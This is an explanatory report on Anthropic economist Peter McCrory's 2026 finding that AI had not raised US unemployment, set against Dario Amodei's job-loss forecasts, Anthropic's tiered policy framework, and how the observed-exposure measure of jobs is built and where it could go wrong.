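# Peter McCrory's finding of no significant AI impact on the US labor market

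## What McCrory wrote in July 2026

Peter McCrory heads economic research at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. On 22 July 2026 he published an essay on X titled "Why hasn't AI increased unemployment?" He argued that AI had not meaningfully raised unemployment in the United States because, although it takes over some tasks, it mostly makes skilled workers more productive, and they still have to direct it. The essay drew notice partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned since May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

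Before joining Anthropic, McCrory led labor research at LinkedIn's research institute and, earlier, covered the US economy for J.P. Morgan, according to his personal website. His CV there lists a study he co-wrote on how pandemic stay-at-home orders affected unemployment, which used data on claims for jobless benefits. He uses the same kind of data in the July essay.

### The exact claim

McCrory's central sentence has been quoted in two versions that make slightly different claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune magazine article *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, quoted McCrory as writing that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. In The AI Daily Brief's podcast episode *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026), the host read long stretches of the essay aloud. In that version, McCrory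 opens with his view that "AI has caused no material increase in the unemployment rate to date".

Fortune's sentence covers the whole labor market, including hiring, wages and hours, while the podcast's covers only unemployment. But Fortune's states only that no effect is visible, and the podcast's makes a claim about cause. Most of McCrory's evidence concerns unemployment, and it consists of effects that don't appear in the data. It therefore best supports a narrower and more cautious claim, that no AI-caused rise in US unemployment was visible up to mid-2026. The word "material" also leaves room for small effects.

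McCrory posted the essay on his own account, where his profile describes the views as personal, as the podcast's host pointed out. Some retellings paraphrase the essay as saying that Anthropic itself sees no impact. McCrory did present it as a synthesis of 18 months of Anthropic's economic research, so it is more than a private opinion. In a policy paper, Anthropic warned that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor" if its capabilities keep advancing. That warning is about a possible future, so it doesn't contradict McCrory's finding about the record so far.

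### The national figures

McCrory started from the unemployment rate, which was 4.2 percent in June 2026. The Census Bureau surveys about 60,000 households each month for the Current Population Survey (CPS), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) computes the rate from their answers. The rate is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by the number who are working or looking. If AI were pushing people out of work faster than they found new jobs, and they kept looking, the rate would rise.

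The unemployment rate had not climbed. McCrory noted that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regards 4.2 percent as consistent with full employment and stable prices. Full employment in this sense still leaves some people between jobs. In May 2025, Adriana Kugler, then a Fed governor, had judged the same 4.2 percent close to maximum employment, as Allwork.Space (2025) reported. The rate therefore ended where it began after more than a year of rapid progress in AI. In between, the labor market slowed through the summer of 2025 and then stabilized, according to Fed governor Barr (2026) in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*

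A steady unemployment rate can mislead, though, because it doesn't count people who stop looking for work or leave the country. In spring 2026, a Reuters columnist argued that net hiring had almost stopped and that the rate held steady only because fewer people were looking for work, largely due to the Trump administration's immigration policies. The columnist cited Fed research estimating that close to zero job growth was needed to keep the rate steady. If that is right, the rate can stay flat even when demand for workers is very weak, whatever the cause.

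McCrory's next indicator partly answers this objection. The prime-age employment ratio, which the BLS also computes from the CPS, is the share of all people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. Because the population it covers includes people who aren't looking for work, a displaced accountant who stops searching still lowers this ratio, even though he no longer counts in the unemployment rate. McCrory reported that the ratio was near its highest level in several decades, which counts against the idea that large numbers of mid-career workers have dropped out of the labor force. But the ratio can stay high while job growth stalls if lower immigration shrinks both the population and the workforce. It also leaves out everyone under 25, the age at which many people look for a first office job.

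He then turned to job vacancies. The BLS asks employers how many positions they are trying to fill, and economists divide that number by the number of unemployed people. The ratio was just over 1 in April 2026, which some economists read as a rough balance between labor supply and demand. Displacement by AI would lower the ratio, because employers would post fewer jobs and more people would compete for them.

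New claims for unemployment insurance, which the Labor Department publishes weekly, had stayed low for four years. Claims are the fastest of the indicators and would normally rise within weeks of a wave of layoffs. However, they cover people who lose jobs, and graduates who cannot find work generally do not qualify.

That gap matters more than usual in this period because, as McCrory wrote, the United States had since 2022 gone through the largest labor market slowdown on record outside a recession, with employers doing little hiring and little firing. In such a market, unemployment claims stay low and most people with jobs keep them, but those looking for work struggle to find it. The national figures rule out mass layoffs fairly convincingly, but they are much weaker evidence about employers who stop recruiting.

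### Whether an effect should be visible yet

McCrory argued that AI was already big enough to affect these figures. He wrote that about 20 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function, as did 40 percent in the information sector, which accounts for 5.5 percent of GDP. He added that quality-adjusted AI output had grown by more than 2,000 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025. "Quality-adjusted" means that a better model counts as more output, just as statisticians treat a faster computer as more computer for the money. At that rate, output grows more than 21-fold in one year and more than 400-fold in two.

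The adoption figure can also support the opposite conclusion. HRD America's *AI jobs apocalypse?*, an article on a news site for personnel managers, traces the one-in-five figure to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey and treats it as a reason why broad disruption has not yet appeared. Both readings are defensible because the figure counts firms without measuring how heavily they use AI. A company that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The output figure has a similar weakness because it measures how much AI developers supply, not how much work AI has taken over. It also starts from a small base, as McCrory acknowledged.

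McCrory's better argument here is about productivity. Output per hour grew by 2 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with 1.6 percent in the four years before the pandemic, and he believed AI was beginning to contribute to that difference. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds that gains in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and equipment do not explain, were more modest. The evidence for any macroeconomic effect is therefore thin. This weakens the inference from "no rise in unemployment" to "AI does not displace workers", because a technology that has barely reached most firms would not change the national unemployment rate whether or not it displaces workers.

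### What a national average can hide

If the occupations most open to automation employed 2 percent of the labor force, and AI raised unemployment among those workers from 4 to 9 percent, the effect on them would be disastrous, but the national rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Because the national rate changed by about that much between March and June 2026, falling from 4.3 to 4.2 percent, no one could identify the damage from that figure alone.

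Looking only at the workers most exposed to AI produces the opposite mistake, which is to blame AI for a general rise in unemployment. According to a brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. AI is unlikely to explain an increase that was larger among the workers least exposed to it. Separating a general slowdown from a specific effect of AI requires comparing the two groups.

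McCrory's case therefore relies more on a comparison between groups of workers than on the 4.2 percent figure. He reported that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to workers in other roles, and that newer BLS data had not changed the result.

### How far the claim reaches

The claim covers the United States up to the summer of 2026. McCrory called the future "quite uncertain" and wrote that AI might still displace labor in ways it had not so far, but he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

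The finding is also chiefly about unemployment. McCrory called the evidence mixed on whether AI was displacing anyone at all, even on a scale too small to show in national statistics, and said he was unconvinced. The one exception he allowed was that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had weakened over the past year or so. He urged caution about the cause, since higher interest rates, trade disputes and general uncertainty also discourage hiring, and affect newcomers first. That caution is fair, but the same economic turbulence would also make it impossible to rule AI out as a cause.

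McCrory named technical writers, data entry workers, customer support representatives and computer programmers as people whose core tasks AI can reliably handle, and noted that the BLS projects slower growth through 2034 for occupations with higher exposure to AI. He thought the overall picture was still benign because jobs include more than the tasks AI can automate. He wrote that there is no job in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations and their typical tasks, for which Claude systematically handles every task. He described AI so far as a "skill-biased, labor-augmenting" technology, meaning that it raises what workers can produce, especially skilled workers.

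### An established line

McCrory had said most of this before July. In January 2026, when Anthropic released a report on how people use Claude, he stressed both the uncertainty and the need for people. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight and direction "that much more valuable".

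*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published on 5 March, provided the statistical basis for the July essay. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022, but suggestive evidence that hiring of young workers had slowed. The July essay repeats both findings. Later in March, McCrory told reporters that too much of the debate treats AI as "something that happens to you". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026), he argued that people can learn to get more out of AI, citing data in which people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 percent higher success rate in conversations with it. Anthropic's researchers conceded that more capable users may have signed up earlier.

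In April he said he was surprised by how little of AI's potential employers were using. He told Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic economics chief talks about the jobs that could be killed*, that AI could in theory speed up about 94 percent of coding tasks, while actual use covered closer to 30 percent. This remark is in slight tension with the July essay, because if the gap is mostly due to slow adoption, unemployment could still rise as firms catch up. In July McCrory leaned towards the other explanation, that AI cannot do some of the work well without people, in which case unemployment could stay steady.

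At a Harvard forum in September, McCrory, by then Anthropic's chief economist, said again that AI appeared so far to complement skilled workers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He also said he expected AI to widen inequality between workers, because its adopters tend to be better paid.

### Reception

Most early responses came from people on X. Andy Hall of Stanford University had predicted that a real political backlash against AI would begin once unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points. Hall wrote that the country had not yet reached that point and that the essay helped explain why.

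IT之家's *Anthropic首席经济学家：短期内AI不会取代大量工作岗位* (2026) reported that the billionaire investor Mark Cuban replied to Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who had shared the essay with a comment. Cuban argued, in remarks quoted at length in Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Says AI Will Probably Never Learn These Two Skills* (2026), that models do not know the consequences of their actions and receive information late, whereas people know what will get them fired and can see what is in front of them. He thought AI would lack these abilities for a very long time, perhaps forever. McCrory had claimed much less, and had warned that the value of human expertise might fade as models improve.

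Trace Cohen raised the objection most relevant to the evidence, writing that AI's effect may appear "first in hiring, not layoffs", through fewer junior roles, smaller teams and slower replacement of people who leave. A company that shrinks this way generates no jobless claims, and national indicators would be slow to show the change.

The technology commentator Robert Scoble was pleased to see "marketing that isn't full of fear" from Anthropic. The company employs McCrory and sells the product whose effects he was assessing, although anyone can check the public labor statistics he cited. In Fortune, Lichtenberg put more emphasis on the contrast with Anthropic's usual tone and presented the essay as a rebuttal of the company's chief executive.

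## What Amodei had warned, and whether the two conflict

Whether McCrory's essay rebuts Amodei depends on what Amodei predicted and when he expected it to happen. Between May 2025 and December 2026, Amodei spoke or wrote about AI and jobs at least six times. He alternated between emphasizing lasting unemployment and higher output per worker, and he gave numbers and dates mainly for the unemployment forecast.

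### The warnings in order

Amodei told two reporters from the news site Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of the entry-level jobs in white-collar work and raise the unemployment rate to between 10 and 20 percent. Axios published the forecast on 28 May 2025. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) he also imagined an economy in which cancer is cured, output grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He wanted the government and AI companies to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect.

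The reporters described how Amodei and others expected the job losses to happen. In 2025 people used AI mainly for augmentation, meaning help with their work. Amodei expected companies to move towards automation, in which AI does the job itself, within "as little as a couple of years or less". Employers would see the savings almost overnight. They would stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace existing staff with AI. If the losses follow that sequence, national unemployment could stay low until late in the process. A calm labor market in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, but the forecast is also hard to test before its deadline.

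The phrase "white-collar bloodbath", which later coverage attached to Amodei, came from the reporters, who used it in their headline and narration but never quoted him saying it. Two days later, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) described him as urging the industry to stop "sugarcoating" this white-collar bloodbath. Only "sugarcoating" was in quotation marks, but a hurried reader could easily take the whole phrase for his wording. "Bloodbath" also suggests mass firings, whereas the sequence the reporters described begins with employers not advertising jobs.

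Amodei repeated the forecast on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* gave the horizon as the next five years, which would end in November 2030 if counted from the broadcast. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that he stood by the range of 10 to 20 percent. He said that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine no significant effect on jobs, and he worried that the effect would be broad and faster than with earlier technologies. Because he was warning about what would happen without intervention, low unemployment after strong government action would not refute him. But the measures he wanted were still proposals in June 2026, so they cannot explain that month's low unemployment.

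On 26 January 2026 Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In Lichtenberg's summary, AI would displace the least skilled work first, then more skilled work, and might leave a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages. This went further than the 2025 forecast, which gave a peak for unemployment but not how long it would last. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to tasks those machines couldn't do, but a general substitute would eventually be able to do those tasks too. Amodei also suggested ways to avoid this outcome, such as steering firms towards using AI for "innovation" over "cost savings". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more valuable than the warnings.

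Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May 2026, when he shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He credited the idea to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. He also warned that AI was moving faster than all previous technologies and that the strain on the economy might cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, considered this caveat fundamental, because markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain.

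In June, about a month after taking a more hopeful tone, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He added that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI broadly replicates human cognition. In a footnote he recalled his January argument that the mechanisms that restored employment after earlier technologies might not keep up with this one. One is the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use can increase its use so much that total demand rises. The other is comparative advantage, which leaves people with work even when machines are better at everything, as long as the machines are more valuable doing other work. The essay contains no unemployment forecast. Amodei denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and expected AI to create new opportunities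 too, noting that teams of a few people were already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

His latest remarks came in a post on X on 6 December 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he opposed any pause in AI development by the United States alone. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low" but added that "we should try". *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, reported that he also thought the deployment of AI might need to slow because of the risk to employment. Slowing deployment, meaning the use of existing AI, is a different proposal from pausing the development of new models. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) made the weaker claim that employment risks could affect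 when AI systems are introduced. Neither outlet quoted his words on employment or reported how high unemployment would have to be before deployment slowed. A week earlier he had published an essay presented as "Part Two" of his September call for slower AI development, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

### Testing the May 2025 forecast

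The forecast contains one claim about unemployment and another about entry-level jobs. The period it covers, counted from publication, began on 28 May 2026 and ends on 28 May 2030.

Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, which rules out the earliest version of Amodei's forecast, in which it reaches 10 percent after one year. The forecast could still come true by a later date. To reach 10 percent by May 2030, the rate would have to rise 5.8 points in 47 months, or about an eighth of a point a month. It rose nearly twice as fast in the recession that began in December 2007, from 5 to 10 percent in 22 months. To reach 20 percent by May 2030, it would have to rise by a third of a point a month, about 1.5 times as fast as in that recession and for more than twice as long.

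For Amodei's prediction to be right, AI would also have to cause the rise in unemployment. An ordinary recession could bring unemployment to 10 percent by 2029 without confirming his prediction.

The claim about jobs is harder to test, because no standard government statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". A test would need a definition, perhaps office jobs held by people in their first few years of work, and a baseline, which could be the number of such jobs in May 2025 or the number that would have existed without AI. Positions that employers never advertise should also count as losses, because Amodei expected the change to begin with them. A reasonable version of the claim is that by May 2030 AI will have halved the number of people in early-career office jobs, relative to people of the same age in other work.

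Half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear without unemployment coming near 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range. Suppose these jobs made up 10 percent of the labor force, half of them vanished, and nobody affected found other work. Unemployment would rise by 5 percentage points, from 4.2 to 9.2 percent. It would reach Amodei's range only if more experienced workers also lost their jobs, or if entry-level office jobs made up a larger share of the labor force than in this example. In practice, many graduates would take other jobs or stay in education, so unemployment would rise by less.

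Amodei's forecast is hard to test fairly, mainly because he said "could" and gave no probability. Strictly speaking, no outcome can prove it wrong, though evidence can make the danger look more or less likely.

### Where the two differ

Amodei and McCrory differ little on what has happened so far. Amodei was making forecasts, and he did not claim in any of the six statements that AI had already raised national unemployment. In a policy framework that accompanied his June essay, Anthropic wrote that US evidence "already suggests" weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations, citing McCrory's study with Massenkoff among its sources. McCrory accepts that hiring has weakened for these workers but is less ready to blame AI.

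Lichtenberg argued that there is a conflict even here. If AI were replacing junior consultants, lawyers and financial analysts at the pace Amodei described on 60 Minutes, he reasoned, unemployment in exposed occupations should already have risen relative to other occupations. That would follow if the losses came at an even pace. Losing half of the jobs over five years would then mean losing 10 percent of them each year, or about 6 percent between November 2025 and June 2026, which might well show. But Amodei and the Axios reporters had described a change that starts slowly, then speeds up, and that begins with hiring. McCrory's result is good evidence against an even decline that began in 2025, but much weaker evidence against one that begins in 2028.

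The two could more easily disagree about the coming year. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027, a period within Amodei's window. But Amodei never said how likely he thought an early rise was. In June he wrote that one or two more years of progress at the existing rate would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Companies would still need time to put such systems to use, so even on his schedule unemployment might be low in mid-2027. If McCrory is right and the unemployment rate is still 4.2 percent then, it would have to rise by about a sixth of a percentage point a month to reach 10 percent by May 2030, which is slower than it rose after December 2007.

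McCrory and Amodei differ most about the period to 2030, mainly in how much weight they give to the risk of lasting job loss. McCrory called the future uncertain and allowed for an extreme scenario in which AI automates innovation itself. Amodei thinks lasting job loss is likely enough that governments should prepare for it now. This difference stems from a disagreement about how long AI will need people. McCrory says skilled workers still have to direct it and catch its mistakes, while Amodei thinks it may in time replicate so much of human thinking that little is left for them to do. McCrory's evidence comes from the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence about future models.

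Fortune's headline first presented the article as explaining "why Anthropic's CEO was wrong about a white-collar bloodbath", but a later version changed this to "why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet". The later headline fits the article better, since Lichtenberg wrote that McCrory had not proved Amodei wrong outright, though he thought the data undermined the size and timing of the original forecast. He is right about the earliest dates but goes too far on size, because figures from the first weeks of a four-year window cannot show how high unemployment will be at the end of it.

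Lichtenberg also noticed that Amodei's remark about automating 90 percent of a job is close to McCrory's explanation, since both describe AI multiplying what workers can produce. Amodei's position in May 2026 has more in common with McCrory's than with the one Amodei held in January. The speed of change might reconcile Amodei's statements with one another, since the economy adapts if it has time, and he doubts that it will have enough.

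### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic tries to prepare for several outcomes without predicting which will occur. The framework sets out US policies for three levels of disruption and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for moving between them.

| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
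| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies | Wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff, training grants, simpler occupational licensing, better job matching |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, triggered automatically and uniformly across states | Aid for workers in hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to newcomers who cannot find a job |
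| Above historical peaks | Sustained income support, with benefits moving towards a common floor | Public investment in work such as care and teaching; universal basic income, AI wealth funds and new taxes as options to study |

Anthropic recommends starting on the measures for 5 percent immediately. The investment accounts need an early start because they take years to grow, and the company concedes they would not help someone who loses a job soon. Wage insurance would help sooner by temporarily topping up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one, up to a cap. Anthropic notes that US studies found it gets people back to work, while results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

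At about 10 percent unemployment, the company would also support government rules and incentives to manage the pace at which firms displace workers. It insists that these apply to all firms, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to those that do not. Amodei's opposition in December to a US-only pause follows similar reasoning. The December remark about slowing deployment fits this part of the framework, although news reports of it mention no threshold.

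The levels roughly match Amodei's forecast. The forecast's lower end, 10 percent, is the middle level. Its upper end, 20 percent, is above the pandemic peak of just under 15 percent in April 2020 but below the worst of the Great Depression. Anthropic doesn't specify which peak it means. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, below even the lowest level.

The framework is also in slight tension with McCrory's essay of the following month. Anthropic designed its recommendations for the spread of AI capabilities that already existed or would arrive within about a year. So the company thought it worth planning for mass unemployment caused by roughly the same technology that McCrory described as mostly helping skilled workers. The two are compatible, because governments plan for many things they do not expect, and because the technology could take years to spread. But the framework shows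 that Anthropic also took less benign readings than McCrory's seriously.

A trigger based on the unemployment rate would also respond to an ordinary recession, and it would miss whatever the rate misses. Anthropic recognizes part of the problem and wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and workers' share of national income. It also wants a small government unit to track AI's effects by sector, and new computer systems for unemployment insurance, since many states' old ones were overwhelmed during the pandemic. Such details can decide whether a program works. On stage with Amodei in May, Dimon cited federal aid for workers hurt by the NAFTA trade agreement as a model, then admitted that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

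Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for the framework and for a separate proposal on testing AI models, but he gave no figure. In the framework, Anthropic also says it is willing to pay its "fair share" and will fund research into whether its proposals work. This is in one respect vaguer than what Amodei told Axios in 2025, when he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue each time someone used a model. A year later, the framework included levies on AI use only among its options for the highest level of unemployment, and Anthropic was "not yet ready to advocate" any specific policy for that level.

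### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

Amodei's critics suspect that his warnings are a form of advertising. A claim that AI can do half of all junior office work gives employers who want to cut costs a reason to buy it. Axios noted the irony that he gave the 2025 interview after a day onstage promoting what his own products could do. CBS News reported that some in Silicon Valley accused him of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Reason argued instead that the regulation he calls for would benefit Anthropic and other rich companies because newcomers could not afford to comply.

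Amodei tells those who call his warnings hype to ask themselves, "what if they're right?" On 60 Minutes he said that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims, while others depended on the future, and "we're calling it as best we can". When he proposed the token tax, he said it was "not in my economic interest". The tax is his best reply because it would cost Anthropic money, but proposing it costs him nothing, and competitors would have to pay it too. Reason's charge fits mandatory safety tests better than the employment measures, because wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits would put no special burden on a small AI company.

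Since Amodei's change of tone in May 2026, some have suspected the reverse, that Anthropic gains from sounding calm. In his May article, Lichtenberg suggested that either Amodei had learned something new or alarm had become too damaging for a company that was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulatory questions. In June, IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that the heads of AI companies were talking more about sharing the gains as their firms prepared to go public. McCrory's essay, which appeared the next month, would have suited a company that wanted to sound calm.

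Amodei's conduct fits this suspicion poorly. He published his warning about lasting job loss in June, during those preparations. In the same essay he rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing", and wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. Slower deployment, which he raised in December, would presumably reduce Anthropic's sales. The suspicion could still be true of McCrory's essay, whose message was easier on investors, but Amodei's conduct makes a coordinated campaign of reassurance unlikely.

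Anthropic could profit from either message, so its motives are a poor guide to which one is true. A more practical concern is that outsiders may be unable to check the evidence beyond the public statistics, because McCrory relied on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to decide which workers count as exposed to AI. The company concedes in its framework that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story", and asks for rules requiring AI developers, including itself, to report how their systems are used and what happens to workers.

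## How Anthropic measures a job's exposure to AI

To test whether AI has hurt exposed workers, McCrory identifies them with a measure called observed exposure, which he and his Anthropic colleague Maxim Massenkoff introduced in their March 2026 study. It estimates how much of a job's work people already use Claude for, and it gives more weight to tasks Claude does in a person's place than to tasks it only helps with. An older measure, theoretical exposure, covers the work that a language model could speed up if people used it wherever they could. It is a poor guide to who should be losing work today, because a task that AI could do doesn't eliminate anyone's job unless people use AI for it.

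### Building the score

The calculation starts from O*NET, which breaks about 800 US occupations into tasks. For each task, Massenkoff and McCrory take a feasibility rating from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, such as a search tool, and 0 otherwise. The ratings came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was not required to explain them, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a 2026 MIT study of exposure measures by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi.

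People may not use AI for a task even when it could do it. Authorizing drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies has a rating of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Laws, specialized software and the need for a human check can keep AI out of such work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore add a second test based on Anthropic's records of Claude use from August and November 2025. The records include chats and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude through the API. Anthropic matches each request to the O*NET task it most resembles. A task counts only if it has at least 100 work-related records. That is about 0.0025 percent of the records, which implies a total of roughly four million.

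The last component is how people use Claude for the task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which builds its own exposure measure from Claude data, describes the five patterns Anthropic uses to classify requests. Three count as augmentation because people ask Claude to check their work, explain something, or refine an idea over several rounds. The other two count as automation because people hand over a whole task and give either small corrections or no further input. The exposure formula counts all API traffic as automation, on the grounds that a company that connects Claude to its own software has usually built it into a workflow.

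As Mouchel and colleagues restate the formula, a task's coverage is

coverage = F × U × α

F is 1 if the feasibility rating is at least 0.5, and otherwise 0. U is 1 if the task has at least 100 work-related records, and otherwise 0. The factor α (alpha) depends on the mix of automation and augmentation:

α = ½ + ½ × (C × s + P) ÷ (C + P)

C is the number of work-related chats about the task, s is the share of those chats that are automated, and P is the number of API records. α is 0.5 if all the use is augmentation and 1 if it is all automation. A job's observed exposure is the average coverage of its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. O*NET doesn't record those times directly, so Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate them.

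A hypothetical insurance clerk spends 50 percent of the day writing to customers, 30 percent checking policy wording, and 20 percent inspecting damaged property. The writing task has 300 work-related chats, of which 100 are automated, and 200 API records. Counting the API records as automated, the automated share is 300 out of 500, or 60 percent, which makes α equal to 0.8. For policy wording, people only ask Claude for explanations, so α is 0.5. Nobody uses Claude for the property inspections.

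| Task | Share of time | Coverage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to customers | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Checking policy wording | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inspecting damage | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | 0.55 |

Once a task passes the threshold, more use does not change its coverage, so 500 records and 500,000 with the same mix give the same result. A score of 0.55 therefore does not mean that Claude does 55 percent of the clerk's work. Below the threshold, coverage is zero, so with 99 records for letter-writing, the clerk's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.15.

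The threshold also ignores how many people do the task. A task shared by a million clerks can meet it even if very few of them use Claude, and a rare task can fall short even when most of the specialists who do it use Claude. Observed exposure is therefore better at showing whether people have begun giving a task to Claude than at measuring how widely they do so.

### Which jobs score highest

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives are second, because companies increasingly send the job's main tasks to Claude through the API. Data entry keyers, who mostly read documents and type in what they find, score 67 percent, and financial analysts are also among the most exposed. Because augmentation gets only half weight, the programmers' score means that at least half of the use is automated, on average across their covered tasks.

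The gap between use and capability is wide even in the field where people use Claude most. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, observed exposure is 33 percent, while theoretical exposure is 94 percent. Office and administrative jobs have a theoretical exposure of 90 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its potential, and they expect observed exposure to grow towards the theoretical level as models improve and more firms adopt them.

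Part of the gap, however, comes from counting augmentation at half weight. If all the use in computer and mathematical jobs were augmentation, a score of 33 percent would mean that covered tasks took up 66 percent of working time. The true share must lie between 33 and 66 percent, so the gap is still at least 28 points, but it may be less than half as wide as the published comparison suggests.

At the other end, 30 percent of workers have a score of zero. They include cooks, bartenders, dishwashers, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Few of their tasks involve text or software, and none of those tasks appears in the records often enough to count. Across the economy, only 1,354 of the 17,992 distinct tasks in Anthropic's published file have any coverage, by Mouchel and colleagues' count. Anthropic's January 2026 report on Claude use had found more than 3,000 different work tasks in chats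 alone, which means that many tasks do appear but fail one of the tests.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out exposure to other machines, such as robots. According to Anthropic's companion index, *What work can robots do?* (September 2026), about 80 percent of job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Robots could do three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings. If they were already replacing cooks and warehouse workers, workers with zero exposure to Claude would be a poor baseline for judging AI's effect. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, so this problem is small for now.

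### Who the exposed workers are

The workers most exposed to AI are, on average, well paid and well educated. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had zero exposure, using CPS data from August to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The exposed group earned 47 percent more, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. They also tended to be older, and the share of women was 16 percentage points higher, the share of white workers 11 points higher, and the share of Asian workers nearly double.

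The exposed workers behind these averages include financial analysts, but also data entry keyers and customer service representatives, who earn much less and have fewer savings. A policy that treated all exposed workers as well off would overlook the lower-paid ones.

The profile also complicates McCrory's test for higher unemployment, which compares these same two groups. Office workers with degrees and kitchen staff without them would fare differently in a recession or a pandemic even without AI. Choosing workers by observed exposure cannot remove those differences, so the test has to account for them another way.

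### The check against official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory checked the measure against the BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. On this pattern, a job with the programmers' score of 75 percent would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than a job with a score of zero, a difference of less than half a point a year.

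They call this "some validation" and acknowledge that the relationship is slight. Theoretical exposure shows no such link, which suggests that records of actual use add information about which occupations BLS analysts expect to do poorly.

But the projections are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official forecasts were little better than extending existing trends. If the analysts had read about AI and lowered their projections for jobs it seemed to threaten, the agreement between the projections and the exposure measure would partly reflect a shared opinion. A stronger check would compare exposure in 2025 with changes in employment by 2030.

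### Where the measure could go wrong

The measure's most obvious weakness is that it covers only the use of Anthropic's own product. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a lawyer who drafts contracts with a specialized legal AI service adds nothing to the measured exposure of lawyers. The same is true of an accountant who uses ChatGPT. The API records cover only requests that reach Anthropic directly, so they can miss companies that use Claude through another provider. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so coding tasks reach 100 records more easily than equally automatable tasks in other jobs. Programmers probably belong near the top of the ranking, but some jobs below them may score low only because their workers prefer a competitor.

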